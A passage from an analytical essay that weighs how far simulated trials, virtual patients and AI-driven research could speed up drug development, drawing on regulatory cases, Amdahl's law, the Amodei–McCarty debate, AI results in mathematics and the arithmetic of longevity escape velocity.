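where n is the number of patients, s reflects how much patients differ, and b is any systematic error. Adding virtual patients shrinks only the second term. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial. With 8,000 real patients in each group, the trial measures the difference between the groups to within about one percentage point. With 100,000 virtual patients in each group, the margin falls to about a quarter of a point, but if the model exaggerates the benefit by two points, the answer will still be two points out.

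Virtual patients also contain no information beyond what went into the model. Balmus and colleagues describe a simulated hepatitis B trial with 32,000 virtual patients, all derived from data on 386 real ones. The simulation reproduced which patients respond best, but not how many respond. Most such models leave out people who forget their pills, take the wrong dose or use other medicines.

### Simulations that regulators already accept

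The best-known case is a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas software, which uses glucose sensor readings to control an insulin pump. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and includes the errors of real sensors and pumps. It can simulate 24 hours of treatment in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*. Its developers report that six control programs have since reached clinical practice.

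The simulator replaced animal tests, but companies still had to test their devices in people. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients, and that the simulator is mainly useful for ruling out bad designs and trying extreme situations. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes a flaw in the early versions, where a meal affected blood sugar the same way at breakfast as at dinner. The developers corrected this in 2017 with new measurements from people. Diabetes is also well suited to simulation, because physiologists understand how insulin controls blood sugar and a sensor shows within hours whether a prediction was right.

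Regulators use simulation more routinely to predict how the body handles a drug. A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model treats the body as a set of organs connected by blood vessels. In an organ that does not break the drug down, the concentration C follows

V dC/dt = Q(C<sub>in</sub> − C/K),

where V is the organ's volume, Q is its blood flow, C<sub>in</sub> is the concentration in the arriving blood, and K measures how strongly the tissue holds on to the drug. The liver needs another term for the drug that its enzymes destroy.

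A PBPK model replaced some drug-interaction trials of ibrutinib, a cancer drug the FDA approved in 2013. Volunteers took ibrutinib with ketoconazole, which strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down, and their exposure to ibrutinib rose 24-fold. The model then predicted a six- to ninefold rise with two weaker blockers, and the FDA put that prediction in the prescribing information. Models have also replaced trials of new dosing schedules. In 2018 the FDA let doctors give another cancer drug, nivolumab, every four weeks instead of every two, at twice the dose, mainly because of models fitted to data from earlier patients. This is probably the closest that regulators have come to accepting simulated evidence of efficacy, but real trials had already shown that nivolumab works.

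Heart-cell models help predict which drugs could cause torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Companies used to screen mainly for drugs that block a potassium channel called hERG. That screening can reject safe drugs, because blocking a second channel sometimes cancels the danger. The blood-pressure drug verapamil blocks both hERG and calcium channels, and it rarely causes torsade. CiPA, an FDA-supported initiative, instead measures a drug's effect on several channels and feeds the results into a simulated human heart cell.

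In 2017, Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated 62 drugs in 1,213 variants of a heart cell and identified the risky ones with 89% accuracy. Experiments on rabbit hearts were 75% accurate. Doctors already knew the drugs' risks, so this was not a forecast, but it is good evidence that the simulation can do better than the animal test. The problem suits simulation because the danger comes from a few channels that laboratories can measure one at a time.

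### The VICTRE imaging trial

FDA scientists have also tried to reproduce a whole human trial on a computer. Siemens had run the original trial to support the approval of digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays, as a replacement for ordinary mammography. It took about four years and involved 326 women and 31 radiologists. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) describes the simulated version, called VICTRE. The researchers generated 2,986 virtual patients, simulated the path of X-rays through their breasts, and used 30 computer programs instead of radiologists to read the images.

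Tomosynthesis did better in both trials. Each method's score was the chance that a reader would rate an image with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Tomosynthesis raised this chance by 5.9 percentage points in the simulation and 4.3 in the human trial. The computing took about two weeks, but the whole project took 1.75 years because the team first had to build and test the models. Badano and colleagues estimate that the project used a third of the resources of the human trial.

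The two trials gave opposite results for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Tomosynthesis was 2.7 points better at detecting them in the simulation and 4.7 points worse in the human trial. The human result alone could be due to chance, since its standard error was 3.2 points, but the 7.4-point gap between the trials is more than twice that error. Badano and colleagues suggest that the specks looked sharper in the simulation because virtual patients don't move. The trials also defined these lesions differently.

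The FDA already had the human results, so VICTRE did not replace a trial. The VICTRE team says that simulated trials should complement human ones and make them smaller. VICTRE measured only whether readers could find lesions. Researchers have enrolled more than 100,000 patients in a trial to learn whether tomosynthesis is better for women's health. That trial was still under way when *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024) discussed VICTRE.

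### Digital twins and smaller control groups

Strictly, a digital twin is a model of one patient that doctors keep updating with new measurements and use to guide treatment. Balmus and colleagues found no in silico trial that had used one. Drug companies often use the term for something simpler, a prediction of how a trial participant would have done on the placebo.

The company Unlearn makes such predictions with a model trained on control patients from past trials. The new trial still assigns real people at random to the drug or the placebo, and statisticians use the predictions to remove some of the variation between participants. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the actual outcomes, the trial needs a fraction ρ² fewer people. If the whole saving comes out of the control group, that group shrinks to

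(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

of its original size. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) endorsed the method for phase 2 and phase 3 trials in 2022.

The reductions in trial size so far are modest. In 2025, researchers from AbbVie and Unlearn applied the method to a completed Alzheimer's trial and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.39. With those correlations, the trial could have enrolled 9% to 15% fewer people in total, or 17% to 26% fewer in the control group. Halving the control group would require a correlation of about 0.58. Participants would still have had to stay in the trial for 96 weeks.

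Regulators can accept this method fairly easily because real patients still make up both groups, so poor predictions reduce the saving without biasing the result. If simulated patients replaced the control group completely, poor predictions could bias the result.

In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz argues that good enough models of individuals could cut trials from years to months or even weeks, because researchers would know who was most likely to respond. Enrolling only those patients can make a trial much smaller. If a drug helps only a quarter of patients, the average benefit across all patients is a quarter as large as among those it helps, so a trial of all patients needs about 16 times as many people. Simulation has already suggested which patients treprostinil, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, might help. However,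 a smaller trial saves time only on recruitment. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years of follow-up. According to the show's notes, no validated model of the kind he describes is yet available to consumers.

### How regulators decide whether to trust a model

In January 2026, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted M15, its guideline on using models to develop drugs. The EMA adopted it the same month. The FDA issued the US version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), as nonbinding guidance in June.

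Under M15, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the exact role of the model in answering it. It then gives low, medium or high ratings to several things:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model influence | How much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | How badly patients could suffer, and how likely that is |
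| Model risk | The two ratings above, combined |
| Model impact | How far the plan departs from what regulators normally expect |

A company needs more evidence when the model risk is higher. M15 always encourages validation on independent data, and in some cases treats it as essential. Ibrutinib's interaction model would probably have moderate risk, because the company had real data on the strongest blocker and doctors can lower a dose. A plan to replace a phase 3 trial with a simulation would rate high on every line, because the model would be the main evidence that the drug works and an error could harm everyone who took it.

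Researchers do not yet fully follow these rules. For each of five organs, Balmus and colleagues chose the simulated trial that came closest to meeting M15's expectations, and only one of the five had defined the model's exact role. Balmus and colleagues also point out that regulators have barely tested the rules on models that link cells, tissues and organs, the kind Kurzweil's forecast would need.

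The FDA is moving faster to replace animal tests. A 2022 law removed the requirement to test drugs on animals before human trials, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA's Roadmap to Reducing Preclinical Animal Safety Studies* notes that the law explicitly includes in silico tests among the alternatives. In April 2025 the agency published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, according to The Scientist's *Is This the End of Animal Testing?*

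The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes the first year. Under a draft policy, companies developing antibody drugs can often replace a six-month study in primates with a three-month study and other evidence. Another draft sets out how to validate the alternatives. The FDA has accepted alternatives for some narrow questions, such as whether a substance causes skin allergies, but it has none for the tests of long-term toxicity and harm to a developing fetus, which are among the slowest.

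The agency justifies the plan partly by noting that over 90% of drugs that look safe in animals never win approval. The figure overstates the case, since many of those drugs fail only because they don't work, which a safety test isn't meant to detect. A stronger example is TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 it caused organ failure in healthy volunteers within hours of their first dose, because its target works differently in people. Scientists responded by developing better tests on human blood cells. A simulation would have predicted the reaction only if its builders had already known about this difference between monkeys and people.

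### Testing Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil's forecast that simulations will produce key data within hours by the end of the 2020s is already partly true for safety. Once a laboratory has measured a drug's properties, heart-cell models and PBPK models produce useful results within hours. Liver models are also promising. One correctly separated telcagepant, a migraine drug abandoned because of liver damage, from four safer successors, although trial results for the successors were already available. But these models cover kinds of harm that scientists already understand, and trials also reveal harms that nobody thought to simulate.

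Trial results reported in November 2026 for two heart drugs show how much harder efficacy is to predict. The first drug, inclisiran, lowers LDL cholesterol by reducing the protein PCSK9. Before any large trial had shown whether it prevents heart attacks, the SIRIUS project simulated its effects in 204,691 virtual patients. The model predicted 49.7% lower LDL and, over five years, a 25.2% lower risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease.

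The real trial, ORION-4, enrolled 16,124 patients, according to HCPLive's *Inclisiran Reduces Cardiovascular Events in ORION-4 Outcomes Trial* (2026). It found a significant reduction in a slightly different set of events, which included urgent operations to reopen blocked arteries. *Twice Yearly Inclisiran Cuts MACE Risk in First siRNA Outcomes Trial* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that Novartis will not publish the size of the reduction until 2027.

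SIRIUS therefore got the direction right, but the direction was easy to predict. *Current usage of inclisiran for cardiovascular diseases* reports that antibodies against PCSK9 had already cut such events by 15% to 20%. If inclisiran does no better, SIRIUS will have overestimated its benefit by at least a quarter. Inclisiran could plausibly do better, though, because the antibody trials were shorter and the benefit of lowering LDL grows with time.

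The second drug, pelacarsen, lowers lipoprotein(a), another particle that carries cholesterol. People who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks, so researchers had good reason to expect a benefit. *Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a) but does not reduce major cardiovascular events* (Soundappan, 2026) reports that the drug lowered lipoprotein(a) by 77.7% but did not reduce heart attacks and similar events. Nobody appears to have published a simulation of this trial, but one built on the genetic evidence would probably have predicted success.

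To predict whether such a drug works, a simulator has to get two links right. The first is the drug's effect on the particle in the blood, which a short study can measure. The second is the particle's effect on heart attacks. For inclisiran, the model's builders could take the second link from trials of earlier LDL-lowering drugs. For pelacarsen, the trial was the way to find out whether the second link existed. In a disease such as Alzheimer's, whose causes scientists still dispute, a simulator's builders would have to guess what the trial is meant to discover. An AI virtual cell could help with the first link, but it would not predict how a person's memory changes over several years.

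Kurzweil forecast that simulation would supply only "some" of the key data by 2030, and he will probably be right if that includes data on drug interactions, heart rhythm and new doses of proven drugs. But simulated trials have never replaced human ones for drugs with a new mechanism, and they are very unlikely to do so by the end of the decade.

### It takes real trials to replace real trials

Researchers can show that a simulated trial is as good as a real one only by comparing it with real ones. The treprostinil model needed five trials to calibrate it and a sixth to test it. SIRIUS used at least three trials to build its model and three more to check it.

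A convincing test of simulators in general would need many more forecasts. Suppose a simulator forecast that 60 drugs would succeed, and all 60 did. Statisticians could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of its positive forecasts were wrong, if future drugs resembled those 60. A replacement for trials would be most valuable for drugs with new mechanisms, but those drugs might not resemble the ones tested.

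This circularity is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because companies run hundreds of large trials anyway and modellers could publish a forecast for each one before the results arrive, as the SIRIUS team did. If they started with trials that are about to finish, they might collect 60 results in only a few years. The bigger difficulty is that most diseases have no simulator worth testing this way.

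The feedback also comes slowest where a simulator would save the most time. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial took only about three months to find that the steroid dexamethasone saves lives in severe COVID-19, because researchers could see within 28 days who had survived. A simulator could save little time in a trial like that. It could save years in a trial of heart disease or dementia, but modellers would also wait years to find out whether their forecast was right. If regulators stopped requiring the trials, modellers could no longer check their forecasts against them, much as weapons scientists can no longer test a complete weapon.

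### The cost of waiting

Kurzweil also argues that getting lifesaving drugs to patients faster may save many lives. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, 5,000 people it would have saved die during a five-year trial. Those deaths get far less attention than deaths from a drug that regulators approved too soon. A regulator who counted both equally would accept some simulations that are less reliable than a trial.

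How reliable simulated patients would have to be depends on how much harm a bad drug does. Suppose the drug, if it doesn't work, kills 1,000 people a year, and without a trial doctors would take ten years to notice. Skipping the trial then saves lives on average only if the drug has more than a two-thirds chance of working. The threshold is lower for most drugs, because those that fail are usually useless rather than deadly. But patients on a useless drug may be missing a better one, and without a trial their doctors might never find out that the drug doesn't work.

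In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to many heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a trial with about 1,500 patients, 63 of those taking the drugs died, compared with 26 on the placebo. A simulator that scored drugs by how well they suppressed irregular heartbeats would have given both high scores.

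Regulators can also shorten the wait without giving up the trial. Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, while the company continues to test whether patients live longer. A simulator with a good forecasting record could support more such approvals. But once patients can get a drug from their doctor, fewer will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

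## How much faster research would go

Even if every new drug still has to go through trials in people, a simulator could shorten the years of work before them. How much this speeds up a whole drug programme depends mainly on how long the remaining steps take.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can divide among themselves. The same reasoning applies to any job whose steps follow one another. Suppose the steps that take up a share p of the total time become s times faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p for the unchanged steps plus p/s for the faster ones, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

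S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A drug programme might last 12 years, including five years of research before the first trial in people. If simulation made those five years instant, the programme would still take seven, so the speedup S would be 12/7, or about 1.7. A fairly modest simulator that made the early research ten times faster would bring most of that gain, cutting the programme to seven and a half years.

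Five years is a reasonable estimate for the early research. According to OpenAI, going from research to approval takes 12 to 15 years, and the median new drug spends 8.3 of them in clinical development. If everything except clinical development became instant, programmes would go 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. The average length of trials also rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Faster regulatory review would save less time than many people think, because the FDA has cut its review from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992.

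Insilico Medicine has a molecule ready for safety studies about one and a half to three years sooner than the industry average, but that makes a 12-year programme only 1.1 to 1.3 times faster. Mahajan, who works at Noetik, a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, argues in *AI After Drug Development* that coming up with candidates isn't what holds up new treatments. Some companies have therefore turned to clinical trials, which are the slow part. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes one of them, Formation Bio, which uses AI to speed up trials.

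### More drugs a year, and the wait for each one

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work, only faster. But a simulator with good predictive validity could also change which drugs enter trials, which could matter much more. Only 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, by OpenAI's figures, so companies start nearly 13 clinical programmes for each drug that reaches patients. If better predictions tripled the success rate to about 24%, the same number of programmes would produce three times as many drugs. With perfect predictions, they would produce almost 13 times as many.

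Yet tripling the number of new drugs a year would not make any of them arrive sooner. If a drug enters its first trial today, patients will wait about eight years for it, whether ten or thirty drugs are approved in the year it arrives.

A higher success rate shortens the wait for the first effective treatment for a disease if companies try one candidate after another. Suppose each failure takes four years and the eventual success takes eight. The average wait is then 54 years if each candidate has an 8% chance of success, and 21 years if each has a 24% chance. Companies usually test several candidates at once, so real waits are shorter and better predictions would shorten them by less. No success rate can bring the wait below the eight years that one successful programme takes.

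### The 1998 argument over Vinge's claim

People were arguing about whether faster computation means faster progress long before AI designed drugs. In September 1998, members of a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology debated Vinge with him about his idea of the singularity. He defended the idea that progress could become almost vertical by repeating his comparison with evolution. He thought another jump like the one from natural selection to human thought was plausible because machines will run simulations faster than brains can.

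The economist Robin Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved, and in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) he gave two reasons to doubt it. Progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Then computers became vastly faster, and the rate of progress hardly rose. He also argued that computers had in effect made engineers much smarter for decades without making chips improve any faster, because the engineers' tasks got harder too.

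The philosopher Max More had a different objection, that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. He thought millions of such minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His example was office computers, which businesses used for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

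Hal Finney, a programmer, answered Hanson that there might be a threshold. Because crude simulations contribute little, he would not expect the early growth of computing to show up in the economy. But simulations were becoming larger, more detailed and more realistic, and he expected the world's computers to have more total power than all human brains combined within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if progress followed total computing power, it might double only every two years, which was perhaps too slow for Vinge's scenario. Vinge did not address growth rates. He wrote that if he had to bet, the most likely outcome was a very sudden singularity, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software.

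The next 25 years mostly fit Hanson's view. The fastest supercomputer of 2025 was over a million times as fast as the fastest of 1998, while the world economy kept growing at around 3% a year. However, the same would be true if computers were still below Finney's threshold. Finney could not say how much computing power it would take to reach that threshold, so his answer is hard to refute but not very useful as a forecast. More's objection holds whether or not computers have passed a threshold, because a mouse takes just as long to age however fast computers are.

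### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes More's objection seriously but still expects a very large acceleration. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks that science with abundant intelligence would run short of other things, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots.

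| Limiting factor | Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
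| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors, and nothing travels faster than light |

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. He predicts that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

The argument for a tenfold speed-up starts from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one of these a year and that together they drive more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier. Most don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

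His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which he says biologists knew about for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. Japanese researchers did notice the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but nobody knew that they belonged to an immune system until the mid-2000s. Researchers made one important step by searching databases, where they found that the sequences between the repeats match the DNA of viruses. An AI might well have found this sooner, but other steps required experiments on live bacteria.

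The tenfold figure also depends on the rest of biology speeding up as well. If the major discoveries drive half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, progress is 5.5 times as fast. Amodei reaches ten by assuming that nearly everything else follows from those discoveries. Even at 5.5 times the speed, a decade would bring 55 years of progress, which is still within his forecast.

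Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. His idea of a fixed delay makes these views consistent, even though both could mean going a hundred times as fast. Suppose an unavoidable chain of experiments takes four years, and AI does everything else 200 times as fast. A century of progress then takes four and a half years, and a thousand years of progress takes nine. This assumes that the chain stays the same length, but a thousand years of biology probably contains many more experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

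One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* raised the opposite objection, asking how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair question, but it isn't a reason to expect any particular speed.

Amodei's forecast relies much less on simulation than Kurzweil's does. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, carries them out by controlling robots or instructing people, and invents new instruments. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI would merely be a tool for analysing data. He mentions simulations only briefly, as one way to reduce the number of rounds of clinical trials. His forecast could therefore come true without an accurate simulator of the cell.

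### Would better drugs have faster trials?

Amodei also thinks that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support him. A trial has to record about 1,600 heart attacks to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that reduces them by 15%, but only about 90 if the drug halves them. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised within about nine months. Pfizer's trial needed only 170 cases of the disease to show that its vaccine worked, and because of the pandemic, these occurred in less than four months.

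In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that clinical trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this a common but flawed view, because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The excerpt in Marginal Revolution (2026) explains that trials are hard to shorten because chronic diseases take years to cause disability, organ failure or death. Ageing is the most extreme case, since showing that a drug reduces mortality would mean following large numbers of people for decades.

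They are partly talking about different diseases. Better drugs would shorten many trials, especially of cancer and infections, but would save the least time on slow diseases, where even an enormous benefit takes years to appear. Trials are also a source of discoveries, not only a delay at the end of research. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo wants researchers to run more of them and collect better data, so that each one improves the next drug.

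### Faster experiments and better measurement

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, replied to Amodei within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress*. He shares the hope but thinks many of the bottlenecks in biology today are physical rather than computational. If a biologist puts a plant gene into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. The biologist has to try it, and just copying the gene and getting it into the cells takes up to a week.

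McCarty would start by speeding up that week. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, but another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, divides in under ten. Using it, or avoiding cells altogether, could take a day or two off many experiments. Cheaper DNA would help too. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to $0.10, and has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, so testing one that a computer has designed costs hundreds of dollars before the experiment starts. Faster design software makes this worse in one respect, because it produces more proteins to pay for.

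McCarty also wants better measurement. Biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. Cells are hard to predict partly because their proteins can substitute for one another. When researchers deleted the gene for an important growth protein, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. McCarty is hopeful about new tools, including engineered cells that package and release samples of their own RNA, so biologists can follow a cell's gene activity without killing it.

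McCarty and Amodei disagree mainly about what has to come first. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better instruments before they can train an AI that understands cells. Amodei expects AI to invent the instruments. Both could be right at different times, since even a limited AI might help build an instrument whose data improves the next AI. But McCarty deliberately leaves out animal tests and clinical trials. Even if his proposals cut laboratory time to almost nothing, the time those tests and trials take would still limit how much faster each drug could be developed, as Amdahl's law describes.

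Biology is hard to automate, which makes it hard to speed up experiments with robots. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project in his laboratory that kept failing. It took six months to find out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. A robot would have had to notice an oily film on the dish that nobody had told it to look for.

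Stephen Malina, an engineer at a gene-therapy company, compares biology with software in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*. He writes that a full round of mouse experiments takes at least two to four weeks, so a team can manage perhaps 13 to 26 rounds a year. A programmer, by contrast, can test an idea in minutes. Automation already works well for some tasks. For example, a robotic system called PRANCE evolves proteins by repeatedly mutating them and keeping the best, with little human help. But this requires a goal the robot can measure and a limited set of mutations to explore.

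Malina also suggests using narrow simulators to skip some experiments. For example, a model that predicted whether a type of cell will make a particular protein could save protein designers weeks of work each time. Such a model would be much easier to build than a virtual cell, and Malina estimates that it would save researchers decades of time in total. It would shorten the chain of experiments that Amodei worries about, because a designer could discard a bad protein and try another on the same day.

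### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to see how fast AI can work when testing an answer takes almost no time. Mathematicians don't have to wait for animal experiments, and they can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. In six months, AI systems, or people working closely with them, resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. They resolved nearly a third of the top 300, which would have taken over 25 years at the average rate since 1975. That is about a fiftyfold speed-up, five times what Amodei forecast for biology.

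By Binder's rough estimates, the computing for a typical solution cost about $110, and translating a proof into Lean cost about $940, but the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, cost $2.7 million. The most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, shows why machine checking matters. Pagel (2026) describes it in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* as four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read the code, and would probably miss things.

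When checking results takes little time and money, failed attempts also waste little. In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, solving 63% of those completely and special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. The model got nowhere on roughly nine problems out of ten, which hardly mattered, whereas a drug company that failed as often in phase 3 trials would go bankrupt.

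### How a proof checker resembles a perfect simulator

A proof checker, like a perfect simulator, never gives a bad candidate a high score by mistake. This removes the optimizer's curse, so a larger search can only help. Developers can also train a model by letting it attempt proofs and rewarding the ones that pass, without collecting any data from the outside world. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution, so the only remaining task is to find one.

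But Lean's rules are part of what makes something a proof, while a simulator's rules are a theory about cells or patients that may be false. Mathematicians have nothing left to test once a proof passes, but a drug that passes a simulation still has to be tested in real patients to see whether they respond the same way. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says a model's prediction "is not the same as evidence that a drug will help patients".

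Checking a proof is also much easier than simulating a molecule's effects on the body. A proof contains every step of the argument, so the computer only has to confirm that each one follows. A simulator has to calculate the effects itself, and it can do that only if its builders have already captured the relevant biology in equations or training data.

Even an exact checker can verify the wrong statement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must check that this statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues raise this concern about OpenAI's results, 42% of which came with complete Lean certificates. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other results or their proofs by 10 October, and 14 more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. The problem is worse in medicine, where a simulator could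 predict a drug's effect on cholesterol perfectly without showing whether the drug prevents heart attacks, which is what patients care about.

People also want more from mathematics than solved problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One is a theoretically faster method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, but he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Until then, the fiftyfold figure measures how fast AI solves problems and is little evidence of how fast the solutions change anything else.

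### AI in the laboratory

Biologists have also had good results with powerful AI models, but nothing like a fiftyfold speed-up. In May 2025 FutureHouse presented Robin, a system of AI agents that looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. Within about two and a half months they had identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a promising candidate. The evidence so far comes from cells, and a trial would be needed to show whether ripasudil protects patients' sight.

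In December 2025 OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for cloning DNA. Researchers carried out the model's suggestions and got 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA, but the bacteria took as long to grow as before.

Two months later, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed mixtures for making protein without living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. This is close to Amodei's virtual biologist, but the problem suits it unusually well because the reactions take hours and a machine can measure how much protein each one produces. The A-Lab's robots also worked quickly, but new crystals are harder to measure, and people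 argued for two years about what the robots had made.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Amodei admitting that AI companies "haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because his five to ten years begin when sufficiently powerful AI exists, and even an excellent drug that AI designed in 2026 would normally still be in trials in the early 2030s.

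The Ginkgo experiment is a better guide to the likely pace. It tested thousands of mixtures at once, but each round could start only after the previous one finished. A team trying to extend the lives of mice could also treat thousands of animals at once, but each round would take about two years, or perhaps one if the team started with middle-aged mice. Six rounds would take six to twelve years.

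## What longevity escape velocity would ask of a simulator

Faster research would bring longevity escape velocity only if it lowered people's risk of dying as quickly as ageing raises it. From about the age of 30, the risk of dying in a given year doubles roughly every eight years.

### How fast mortality would have to fall

Suppose medicine also lowers the risk at every age by a steady proportion each year. Mortality at age x in year t is then

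m(x, t) = a·e<sup>bx − rt</sup>,

where a sets the overall level, b is how fast the risk rises with age, and r is how fast it falls over time. People get one year older every year, so each person's own risk changes in proportion to e<sup>(b − r)t</sup>. It stops rising only if r is at least as large as b. If the risk doubles every eight years, b is about 0.087, and mortality at each age has to fall by about 8.3% a year. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, put the figure at about 10% and called it "actuarial escape velocity".

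Actual progress is much slower. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast the probability of dying fell in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people.

| Ages | Men, 1992–2019 | Men, 2010s | Women, 1992–2019 | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 2.3% a year | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 55–74 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
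| 75–84 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

If the risk of dying at each age falls by 1.5% a year, a person's risk doubles about every 9.7 years as they age, instead of every eight. A 60-year-old with a 1% risk of dying within the year can then expect to live about 24.5 more years on average, compared with 22 if medicine stood still. Longevity escape velocity would require the risk at each age to fall between 3 and 12 times as fast.

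Reaching escape velocity would also help younger people far more than older ones. If the 60-year-old's annual risk of death stayed at 1% for good, they would live another 100 years on average. An 84-year-old whose risk stayed at 8% would live only another 12 or so. This is why de Grey thinks the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

### Kurzweil's dates and figures

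Kurzweil says medical progress already gives people back part of each year that passes. In Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer*, he puts the gain at "about four months" and expects escape velocity by 2029. By June 2026, according to Business Today, he put the gain at five months and the date at 2032.

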